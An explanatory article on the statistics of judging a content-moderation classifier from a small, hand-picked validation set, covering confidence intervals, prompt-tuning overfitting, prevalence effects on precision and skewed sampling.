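# Can people without machine-learning training judge a classifier from a small, unrepresentative validation set?

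## Classifiers, validation sets and users without training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter has two labels, "spam" and "not spam", while a program that sorts news stories by subject may have dozens. Online moderation, the work of deciding which posts and comments stay up, can also be treated as classification. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a written policy and outputting "violation" or "non-violation".

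Building a classifier used to be a job for specialists. In the usual process, as Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues described it in *Power to the People* (2014), practitioners collected the data, chose which features the program would use, picked a learning algorithm, tuned it and assessed the result. The program's eventual users supplied data and answered questions. Today a forum moderator or a YouTube creator can build a classifier in a few minutes, and usually also decides whether it works well enough to switch on, often after looking at a handful of cases. Whether a handful is enough depends partly on statistics and partly on how people reason from the cases they see.

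### Training, validation and deployment data

Training data are the examples a classifier learns from. A validation set contains examples with known correct labels that the builder keeps out of training and uses to check the classifier. Deployment data are the inputs the classifier receives once it is in use.

Practitioners keep the validation set apart because a program can fit its training examples very closely, even memorise them, and still do badly on new ones. The same problem arises without training in the technical sense. If someone pastes a comment the filter missed into the filter's instructions as an example, that comment becomes training data, and a correct label on the second try is weak evidence about other comments. Practitioners often divide the held-out examples into a validation set for comparing versions during the work and a test set for one final check. A person with a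 couple of dozen comments rarely does this, and "validation set" here covers both.

A good score on the validation set indicates good performance in deployment only to the extent that the validation data resembles the deployment data. A validation set is unrepresentative when its mix of cases differs from the mix in deployment. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or check a classifier and the data it labels in use. Shift can be present from the start because of how the builder chose the examples, or it can arise later, such as when an election or a scandal changes what people write about.

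### A moderator and 20 comments

Suppose a volunteer moderator of an online forum builds a filter for abusive comments and tests it on 20 hand-picked comments, ten abusive and ten acceptable. The filter labels nine of each correctly. Once in use, it will label 10,000 comments, of which 500 (5%) are abusive and 9,500 are acceptable.

The results of the check fit in a small table, which practitioners call a confusion matrix.

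| | Filter's label: abusive | Filter's label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly abusive | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Truly acceptable | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two mistakes are of different kinds. The acceptable comment that the filter flagged is a false positive, and the abusive comment that it let through is a false negative. Four measures come out of the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all inputs labelled correctly: 18 of 20, or 90%.
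- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that deserved the flag. The filter flagged ten comments and nine were abusive, so precision is 90%.
- Recall is the share of inputs deserving the flag that received it: nine of the ten abusive comments, also 90%.
- Prevalence is the share of inputs that truly belong to the class the moderator wants to find: ten of 20, or 50%.

Accuracy, precision and recall agree here only because the moderator chose equal numbers of each kind and the filter made one mistake in each group. They can differ widely. A filter that let every comment through would label 9,500 of the 10,000 deployment comments correctly. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than the 90% the moderator's filter scored on the 20 comments, but its recall would be zero.

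The moderator's validation set is unrepresentative because half of its comments are abusive, compared with one in twenty on the forum. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, so the 90% precision will not hold on the forum. With only 20 comments, even the accuracy figure is uncertain.

A prevalence of 5% is realistic. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) cites earlier measurements that put hate speech at under 2% of posts on Twitter/X, and comments violating a broad set of platform norms at around 6% on Reddit. When abuse is this rare, it makes sense to pick the examples by hand. The moderator would learn almost nothing about recall from twenty comments drawn at random from the forum, because they would include one abusive comment on average, and none about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

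### Who counts as a non-expert

Here, "non-expert" means only that a person lacks formal training in machine learning or statistics. Amershi and colleagues note that potential users of machine learning are often experts in their own field, and they describe a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped proteins by structure for a team of biochemists. The practitioners would produce a grouping, the biochemists would object that two proteins belonged apart or that a cluster was too small, and the practitioners would adjust the parameters. The practitioners relied on the biochemists to tell them whether the grouping was right.

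Users who moderate content are in the same position as the biochemists. As Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, what counts as a violation depends on the policy, the community and the context, so the same sentence may be acceptable in one forum and not in another. A long-standing moderator may know the correct label for a borderline comment better than any engineer could. With a personal filter, there is no outside authority on the correct label. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience to mark comments from political YouTube videos as "keep" or "remove" according to their own preferences. On half of the comments, at most 75% of participants agreed with the majority view, so a filter that suited one participant perfectly would have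 been wrong for many of the others.

People's labelling standards drift as they read, so the participants had instructions to revise earlier labels if their criteria changed. People can also label comments well without knowing how far to trust a score on 20 of them.

Being able to write code doesn't make someone an expert in the relevant sense either. *First LLM Classifier* (Welsh and Willis, 2025) is a free course that teaches journalists to sort text into categories with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. It is open to anyone who has dabbled with code and AI. It also teaches them to evaluate the results, which is unusual for material at this level.

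### Three ways to build one

Researchers have studied labelling longer than any other method for untrained users. The user sorts examples into two classes, and an algorithm learns to separate them. Amershi and colleagues describe Crayons, a 2003 system that let people with no machine-learning background mark parts of an image as foreground or background with brushstrokes. The program redrew its division of the image after each round, and users added strokes wherever it was still wrong. Later systems often use active learning, in which the program selects the examples for the user to label, typically those it classifies with the least certainty.

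Puffin, a recent tool by Wang and colleagues, combines labels with a language model to help YouTube creators sort or hide comments on their videos. The creator writes a short description of the unwanted comments and labels a few examples on which the language model has given inconsistent answers. The software then uses the labels to revise the written instructions instead of training a new model, and the creator reviews the changes. Ten creators, with audiences from under 500 to over a million subscribers, used it for three weeks.

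Writing rules means stating conditions that the program applies literally. The established tool on Reddit, where volunteers moderate discussion communities, is Automod, which looks for particular words, phrases or patterns. Users can combine rules. For example, the rule-writing system in the 37-person study let users remove comments that contained both a personal attack from one list and a political term from another, except comments about gun rights. Users could see exactly which phrase had triggered a removal. The weakness of rules is that no list covers every insult, and a word such as "shoot" appears in harmless comments as well as threats.

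With a language model, users replace the list with a description in ordinary language, which the software sends to the model along with each item. NewsBlur's *Natural language text and image classifiers*, an April 2026 announcement from a service for reading news feeds, gives the example "stories about practical cooking techniques, not restaurant reviews". NewsBlur already had keyword and pattern matching, so its users can now choose between rules and prompts. Before saving a prompt, they can press a button to see how the classifier would score the story they have open, which gives them a validation set of one story.

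Reddit's version is closer to the moderator's situation. Horne's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Rules Hub, a new tool that uses language models to judge whether a post or comment breaks the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators write the rules, can try them on older posts before switching them on, and can inspect logs of what the system did. Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities and has opened it to newly created ones, but says it is not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub and two companion tools will eventually take over enforcement from Automod, which will keep its other functions.

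The study with 37 participants compared all three methods. Each person first labelled 100 comments as a personal validation set, then spent 15 minutes building a filter with each method. Average accuracy was practically the same for all three, so a person shown only those figures would have concluded that the choice of method made no difference. But recall was about 20 percentage points higher with prompts than with labels, and 23 points higher than with rules. Participants had marked an average of 35 comments in 100 for removal, so 20 points of recall means catching about seven more unwanted comments per 100. Since accuracy did not rise, the prompts probably also removed more comments that participants wanted to keep.

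Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to filters in use now. The language model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of the advantage for prompting may differ for current models. Wang and colleagues also selected the comments so that nearly half would count as toxic by an automated score, so their participants, like the moderator, were checking filters on a much higher share of abusive comments than most forums contain.

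### Four judgements inside "is it good?"

A moderator who asks whether the filter is good may want to know how accurate it is, whether it beats another version, where it fails, or whether it is fit for use. The same 20 comments can be decent evidence on one of these questions and poor evidence on another.

The filter's accuracy is the proportion of the 10,000 future comments that it will classify correctly. Estimating this requires enough examples that resemble those comments. A score of 18 out of 20 measures only how well the filter did on those 20 examples.

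The moderator can try to compare the classifier with another version without knowing the true accuracy of either, as long as both label the same comments. If a rewritten prompt got 19 right, it would be ahead by one comment. The moderator also has to decide what "better" means, since one version may catch more abuse while the other removes fewer innocent remarks. Tools can make such comparisons easier. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment with CueFlik, a program for building image classifiers, in which users who could review earlier versions and return to them built better classifiers than users who couldn't, in the same amount of time.

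Hand-picked examples are useful for finding out where the filter fails. One participant in the study of three methods found that a prompt against "harmful descriptions" had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". A single case like that is enough to reveal a fault worth investigating. The moderator could also try sarcasm, or comments that quote abuse to complain about it, and learn something from each. But the moderator can't tell from a set of difficult cases how often the filter will go wrong on ordinary ones.

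Whether a filter is fit for use depends on how much harm its mistakes do and on what happens after it applies a label. Amershi and colleagues give the standard example from email, where letting a piece of spam through usually does less harm than sending a genuine message to the spam folder. Rules Hub can either remove a suspect comment automatically or queue it for a moderator to read. A filter with mediocre precision might be a real help if a moderator reads the comments it flags, but intolerable if it removes them automatically.

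Some classifiers can also abstain, giving no label and leaving the case undecided or passing it to a person. Mazzoni and Failla studied this for moderation by counting only labels with a confidence score of at least 0.8. This score is the model's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. They reported the accuracy of those labels and their coverage, the share of inputs that received such a label.

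## What a small validation set can show

The moderator's filter labelled 18 of 20 comments correctly. Even if the moderator had drawn those 20 at random from the comments the filter will be used on, so that the sample differed from them only by chance, the filter's true accuracy could be almost anywhere from mediocre to excellent. Hand-picking the comments adds a separate error, which a larger set does not fix.

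### The range behind 18 out of 20

Let p be the filter's true accuracy on the forum's comments. Each randomly drawn comment then works like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "correct" with probability p. The number of correct labels among n comments follows the binomial distribution:

P(k correct) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n comments the filter gets right. If a filter's true accuracy is 80%, the formula gives a probability of 0.137 that it gets exactly 18 of 20 comments right, 0.058 for 19 and 0.012 for 20. It would therefore score 18 or better about 21% of the time.

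The moderator knows the score but not p. An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every value of p that fits reasonably well with the score. For 18 out of 20, it runs from about 68% to 99%. The lower end is the accuracy at which a score of 18 or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the accuracy at which a score of 18 or fewer would have that same probability. Over the 10,000 comments in deployment, this range corresponds to between about 120 and 3,200 wrong labels. The "95%" means that if many moderators each drew 20 comments and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

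Recall is harder to estimate precisely because only the abusive comments count towards it. If the moderator draws ten abusive comments at random from all those on the forum and the filter catches nine, the exact interval for recall runs from about 56% to almost 100%. The filter might miss almost no abusive comments, or more than four in ten.

Halving how much a score varies from one random set to the next takes four times as many comments, because the score's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the classifier's true accuracy and n is the number of comments. Even with 100 comments, as in the study by Wang and colleagues, a score of 90% has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%.

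A perfect score also leaves the filter's error rate uncertain. If the filter mislabels a share e of all comments, it will get 20 in a row right with probability (1 − e)²⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A filter that would mislabel 1,400 of the 10,000 comments therefore still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing the check without a mistake. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, where n is the number of comments checked, which gives 15% here. To lower the limit to 1%, the moderator would need to check about 300 comments and find no mistakes.

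### Which error bars to use

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples.

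| Method (95% interval) | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT formula | 71–109% | 77–103% | 100–100% | 28–72% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 56–100% | 68–99% | 83–100% | 27–73% |
| Wilson | 60–98% | 70–97% | 84–100% | 30–70% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 59–98% | 70–97% | 84–100% | 30–70% |

The CLT formula produces accuracies above 100%, and after a perfect score it leaves no uncertainty at all. The Wilson interval is a corrected version that stays between 0 and 100%. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely and updates it with the results. (For 20 out of 20, the exact interval starts at 83%, not at the 86% implied by the 14% limit, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its lower end.)

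Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 examples, the CLT formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller sets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They accept that the CLT formula works when its assumptions hold, but deliberately give no sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and no worse on large samples.

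More recent advice agrees on the main point. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulates samples of 15 to 100 examples, recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy figure, and strongly advises against the bootstrap for samples below 100. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples, so it would give no interval for recall measured on ten abusive comments. The 15-example minimum is a judgement call loosely based on the simulations. The exact interval is still valid for ten comments, but it is so wide that the moderator loses little by not having it.

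All these intervals assume that the examples are independent. Twenty comments from one thread are not independent, because a filter that misclassifies one in-joke will probably misclassify its repetitions. Survey statisticians calculate that when examples come in groups of m, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results are within a group. With four threads of five comments each and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the 20 comments carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

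Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less reliable a language model's test score becomes when the problems come from few sources. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when 100 maths problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The size of the effect depends heavily on the material. Programming tasks from the same software project had much less in common than maths variants from the same template, and 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

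### Comparing two versions

Suppose the moderator rewrites the prompt, and the filter's true accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. If each version has its own random sample of n comments, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n). With 20 comments per version, this is 10.4 percentage points, about twice the 5-point improvement.

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. To meet that standard, the moderator needs about 680 comments per version, from (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2175/0.05². Professional test sets can also be too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, reports that a two-point gap between two models could often be due to chance even on a few thousand items.

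Testing both versions on the same comments requires less labelling than testing each on a separate sample. Only the comments that one version labels correctly and the other gets wrong help show which version is better. If the rewrite corrects the label on 7.5% of comments and introduces an error on 2.5%, the moderator needs about 310 comments in total. If the two versions make unrelated mistakes, they differ on 22% of comments and the moderator needs about 690, which is still half as many as two separate samples would require.

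Even a perfect rewrite of the moderator's filter could not show a statistically significant improvement on the 20 comments, because the original made only two mistakes for it to correct. If two versions are equally good, each comment on which they differ is equally likely to favour either one. Even when all of those comments favour the rewrite, the usual test, the exact form of McNemar's, needs six of them to reach the 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3%). The variant that Arawjo recommends needs five.

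Specialists still disagree about the best interval for the difference. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. In Arawjo's simulations, an older method by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases, and the Bayesian method got worse with more than about 125 examples.

### Tuning on the same examples

Most people try more than two versions. Suppose the moderator tries ten prompts, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and checks each on a separate random set of 20. Each prompt has a 20.6% chance of scoring 18 or more, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.794¹⁰, or about 90%. On average, the best of the ten scores 18.5 out of 20, nearly 93%. A moderator who picks that prompt and trusts its score will overestimate its accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

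In practice the moderator would reuse one set, and the ten scores would tend to rise and fall together because the prompts often mislabel the same comments. If all ten prompts gave identical labels, the chance that at least one would score 18 or more would be 21%, the same as for a single prompt. If every prompt mislabels the same 10% of the forum's comments and the other mistakes are independent, the chance is about 59%. If the mistakes are entirely unrelated, it stays at 90%. But with a shared set, a lucky draw of easy comments raises all ten scores at once. The calculation also leaves out that real moderators write each new prompt after seeing what the last one got wrong on the same comments.

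In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) had 25 researchers and students with some machine-learning background do this kind of tuning on a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The classifier was trained on 400 reviews and relied on about 6,460 words and phrases. For each of 56 prominent words or phrases, participants saw the classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on 100 development reviews with and without it, then chose whether to keep it. Another 2,500 reviews stayed hidden from the participants.

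Over the 56 decisions, the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development reviews but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the hidden reviews. The four-point improvement participants saw did not carry over to new reviews. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.23), so the experiment does not establish that editing made the classifiers worse.

The participants did not base their choices on the score alone. They rated its importance to those choices at just under 2 on a five-point scale, and only about half of the words they removed were ones they would have removed by following the score. A companion experiment with 100 online crowdworkers used invented scores. In both groups, how positive or negative a word sounded influenced choices about three times as much as the score did.

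Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 editing sessions with film reviews, tweets and email, using three learning algorithms and several editing strategies. On average, edits did not improve accuracy on fresh data, whether they followed the score, intuition about words, or a mix of the two. Edits helped slightly when the classifier had only 500 examples for training and development, and hurt accuracy when it had 5,000.

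The study is limited evidence about today's filters. The people who edited real classifiers had taken machine-learning courses or built models, and they removed single words from an older type of classifier, whereas rewriting a prompt can change far more at once. There seems to be no equivalent experiment in which people rewrite prompts. The closest recent evidence comes from language models that revise their own instructions.

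Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models propose four rewrites of the instructions per round for 20 rounds, keeping the best one whenever it beat the current version on a fixed set of examples. They then measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. With a fixed set of 16 examples, the final score on that set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The models saw only failures from a separate pool when writing new instructions, so the gap came from choosing winners on a small set, not from tailoring instructions to its items. A moderator who edits the prompt to fix individual comments in the validation set could end up with a larger gap.

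Tuning on 16 items sometimes helped. On a task that sorts questions into 50 categories, it raised one small model's held-out accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 24.2 points for tuning on 256 items. Most of these gains came from the first rewrite of a crude one-sentence instruction. When Hu and Tang started from a competent instruction, tuning on 16 items appeared to raise accuracy by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

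Pasting the missed comments into the prompt as examples carries a similar risk. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) reports a test with made-up labels in which prompts containing more of the validation examples scored better on the validation set but were less accurate on new cases.

The usual remedy is a separate test set, used once. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For classifiers that use a language model to judge whether an output passes or fails, *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. It suggests putting up to a fifth of them in the prompt and splitting the rest equally between a tuning set and a set for one final test, each ideally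 with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. If the final test contained 40 abusive comments and the filter caught 36, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall would still run from 76% to 97%.

When labels are scarce, stopping prompt revision early also helps. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) recommends only one or two rounds, even with 250 labelled texts. Choosing a confidence threshold on the same comments is also tuning.

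### What a poor score rules out

A small validation set is much more useful for rejecting a filter than for approving one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects, which show up in small samples. The arithmetic supports this, since telling a 60% filter from a 90% one takes about 29 comments per version, compared with 680 for telling 85% from 90% by the same standard. Anthropic adds that more mature systems may need larger sets to detect smaller effects.

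Suppose the moderator's filter had labelled only ten of the 20 comments correctly. A filter with a true accuracy of 90% would get ten or fewer right about seven times in a million, and an 80% filter about once in 400. The exact interval is 27% to 73%, so the moderator can be confident that the filter's accuracy is well below 80%. An accuracy of 70% is still barely possible, since a 70% filter would score that low almost 5% of the time.

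A passing mark of 18 out of 20 likewise screens out poor filters more reliably than mediocre ones. A filter that is right 60% of the time would pass about four checks in 1,000. One that is right 80% of the time would pass about one check in five, though it would mislabel 2,000 of the 10,000 comments.

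## What an unrepresentative validation set hides

The interval around 18 out of 20 assumes the comments were drawn at random, but the moderator picked them by hand. Hand-picking adds an error whose size depends on how much the set's mix of easy and hard comments, or of abusive and acceptable ones, differs from the forum's.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Sort the inputs into kinds. Let aₖ be the classifier's accuracy on kind k, and wₖ the share of the deployment data that belongs to that kind. Then:

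accuracy in deployment = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

The expected score on a validation set has the same form, with the set's own shares, vₖ, in place of wₖ. The gap between the two is:

(v₁ − w₁)a₁ + (v₂ − w₂)a₂ + …

The number of examples does not appear in it.

Suppose the filter labels 95% of easy comments correctly but only 50% of hard ones. On a validation set of 18 easy and 2 hard comments, its expected score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If 40% of the forum's comments are hard, its accuracy on the forum is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

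With 20 comments, the interval for a score of 18 is 68% to 99%, which includes 77%. With 2,000 comments in the same proportions, the score would probably be near 90.5%, with a 95% interval of about 89% to 92%, so the moderator would be much more confident in a wrong answer. A random sample of just ten comments has a typical error of about 13 points (√(0.77 × 0.23/10) ≈ 0.133), so it would be about as accurate as the skewed set of 2,000.

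Surveys had a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with official vaccination counts. One, which recruited through Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. A poll with about 1,000 responses per wave and more careful recruitment was off by about four points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

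Bradley and colleagues write the error as ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ, where N is the population size, n is the number of responses, σ measures how much the true answers vary, and ρ is the correlation between responding and being vaccinated. When n is a small fraction of N, the middle factor is large, so even a slight tendency for vaccinated people to respond more often produces a big error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of 2,700.

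Real classifiers also do better on some kinds of comment than on others, though the gap may be smaller than in the invented example. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, trained a classifier for toxic comments on about 269,000 comments from news sites. It was right on about 93% of the validation comments that mentioned Christians, but on only about 77% to 78% of those that mentioned Black or white people.

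Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, which appeared far more accurate in studies of patients who had symptoms. Some researchers prefer "spectrum effect", because the measured accuracy is valid for the patients studied. The moderator's 90.5% is likewise correct for a forum where one comment in ten is hard.

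### Prevalence and false alarms

The same arithmetic applies to abusive and acceptable comments. On the 20 comments, the moderator's filter had a recall of 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable comments it flags, was 10%. If both rates hold on the forum's 10,000 comments, the filter will correctly flag 450 of the 500 abusive ones and wrongly flag 950 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. Its precision will then be 450/1,400, or about 32%, compared with 90% on the balanced set.

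Accuracy stays at 90%, because the filter is right equally often on both kinds. A moderator who looked only at accuracy would not expect two out of every three flags to be wrong. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

| Prevalence of abuse | Precision with 90% recall and 10% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
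| 5% | 32% |
| 3% | 22% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so the bottom rows are not extreme.

To reach 90% precision at 5% prevalence, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. By the rule of three, the moderator would have to check about 570 acceptable comments without finding a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is that low. One false alarm among ten acceptable comments is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so precision on the forum could be anywhere from about 10% to 95%, even if recall is exactly 90%.

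Training a classifier on too much abuse may also raise its false-alarm rate. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports that some classifiers flagged suspiciously high proportions of tweets, and suggests that a possible reason is the over-sampling of abuse in their training data. Classifiers trained on each of the datasets it tested also showed substantial racial bias.

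### How sets become skewed

A moderator who needs ten examples of abuse will probably think of blatant insults first. Wiegand and colleagues trained and tested the same text classifier on each of six research datasets. They also measured the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a list of abusive terms. That share was 77% in a dataset of Wikipedia comments, where the classifier's F1 score was 88, and 33% in a dataset of Facebook posts, where the F1 score was 70. The datasets differ in other ways, but abuse that relies on sarcasm or stereotypes gives a classifier fewer obvious words to learn from.

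One of the six datasets, a widely used collection of tweets, didn't fit the pattern. Less than half of its abusive tweets contained a listed word, yet the F1 score was 80.5. Wiegand and colleagues traced the high score to how the dataset's creators had gathered the tweets. The creators had searched for terms likely to appear alongside abuse and collected many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so words such as "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two had written more than 70% of the sexist ones.

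The classifier could therefore do well on held-out tweets from the collection by recognising a topic or an author. Without 25 of the topic words, its F1 score fell to 74.7. When Wiegand and colleagues ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. On the other five datasets its F1 scores ranged from 53 to 62, though differences between the platforms could explain some of the drop.

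A language model with a written prompt would not learn this shortcut, because it does not train on the moderator's examples. But a moderator who tested the prompt only on tweets from the same search would still not find out how the model classifies harmless talk about football.

Keyword searches can distort a set by raising the share of offensive posts while lowering the share of offensive posts that are actually abusive, according to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022). For example, a search for swear words also finds posts in which friends swear at each other playfully.

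Researchers who build such datasets collect extra abusive posts for the same reason the moderator does. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and found that nearly all contained far more abuse than a classifier would meet in real use. In the six datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared, the share of abusive posts ranged from about 10% to 58%.

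### When the program or a search chooses the examples

Active learning, in which the program picks the examples to label, also skews the set. Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, simulated the effect on the classifier and its apparent performance. Their simulated user labelled up to 200 Amazon customer reviews in batches of ten. After each batch, the program retrained a classifier and estimated its F1 score by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the labelled reviews and testing on the rest. The researchers compared that estimate with the classifier's F1 score on 10,000 other reviews, which they treated as the true score.

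They ran each condition 100 times on four tasks. In one condition, the program drew the reviews at random. In another, it used uncertainty sampling, selecting the reviews closest to the classifier's dividing line. Some runs began with a keyword search for positive examples, using queries supplied by five data scientists. The table gives the average true F1 score after 200 labels.

| Task (share of positive reviews) | Random | Uncertainty | Search, then random | Search, then uncertainty |
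|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase (78%) | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Five stars (62%) | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.826 |
| Book review (25%) | 0.829 | 0.912 | 0.840 | 0.911 |
| Film or TV review (6%) | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.344 | 0.717 |

Uncertainty sampling produced the best classifiers, especially when positive reviews were rare, but it made their scores misleading. After 200 labels, the estimated F1 score was more than 0.1 too low on the first three tasks. In a typical run on the book task, the estimate fell as the user added labels, while the true score rose to 0.912. The estimate is again a weighted sum, and hard cases get too much weight in it. Levonian and colleagues worry that users would conclude the task was infeasible and give up on a good classifier.

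Users can't correct the estimate by adding 0.1, because on the film and TV task it was too high throughout. The estimate may be too high when a weak early classifier misjudges which reviews are hard. Starting with a search also made early estimates too high on the book and film tasks, though this error faded as the user labeled random reviews.

Random sampling gave the least biased estimates, but these were still noisy for the rare class. On the film and TV task, 200 random reviews include only about 13 positive ones, and the error in the estimated F1 score had a standard deviation of about 0.15. As a compromise, Levonian and colleagues had the program draw two reviews in every batch at random and calculated the score from those alone. This reduced the bias but increased the noise, because the score used only a fifth of the labels.

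The simulated user labelled every review consistently and never lost patience, so the study can't show how real people would react to these scores. But misleading cross-validation scores have been a problem for real users, including a cellist training a classifier on bowing gestures.

### Drawing a fresh sample

The most dependable remedy is to label a random sample of deployment data. Apart from chance differences, the sample has the same mix of comments as the forum, and the moderator doesn't need to know what kinds of comments there are or how common each kind is. The sample represents only the period it comes from, so the moderator may need a new one later.

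Estimating precision takes little work, because the moderator can sample from the flagged comments only. If the moderator checks 50 random flags and finds that 16 are correct, the Wilson interval for precision is about 21% to 46%. That is enough to reject the 90% precision measured on the balanced set.

Recall is much harder to measure. In the example, the filter leaves 8,600 comments unflagged, and only 50 of them are abusive. A random sample of 100 unflagged comments would more often than not contain no missed abuse.

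### Reweighting the examples already labelled

If the moderator knows how common each kind of comment is on the forum, the validation set doesn't need the same mix. The moderator can measure accuracy on each kind separately and weight each result by that kind's share of the forum's comments. If the filter gets 17 of the 18 easy comments right and one of the two hard ones, the reweighted estimate is 0.6 × 94.4% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 77%, which matches the true figure.

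That result depends on whether the filter happens to get the two hard comments right. If it gets both right, the estimate is 97%, and if it gets both wrong, 57%. Each outcome has a one-in-four chance. The reweighted estimate has a typical error of 14.5 points, almost the same as the raw score's 14.7, because reweighting has replaced a systematic error with a random one. But the random error shrinks as the set grows. With 2,000 comments in the same proportions, the reweighted estimate would typically be off by about 1.5 points, while the raw score would still be off by 13.5.

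A moderator who knows what shares of the forum's comments are easy and hard would do better to choose ten of each and reweight the results to match those shares. The typical error would then be about 7.6 points, compared with 9.4 points for 20 comments drawn at random. Overrepresenting hard comments is therefore sensible, as long as the moderator reweights the results.

The moderator can estimate the shares by sorting a random sample of comments by kind, but may be able to estimate prevalence without sorting any. If the filter flags 14% of the forum's comments, and its recall and false-alarm rate are known to be 90% and 10%, prevalence must be (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) develops a more refined method for classifiers that output probabilities. Both methods assume that the comments within each class are like those in the earlier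 data. If the moderator's ten abusive examples were unusually blatant, recall on the forum will be lower than 90%, and the prevalence estimate will be wrong.

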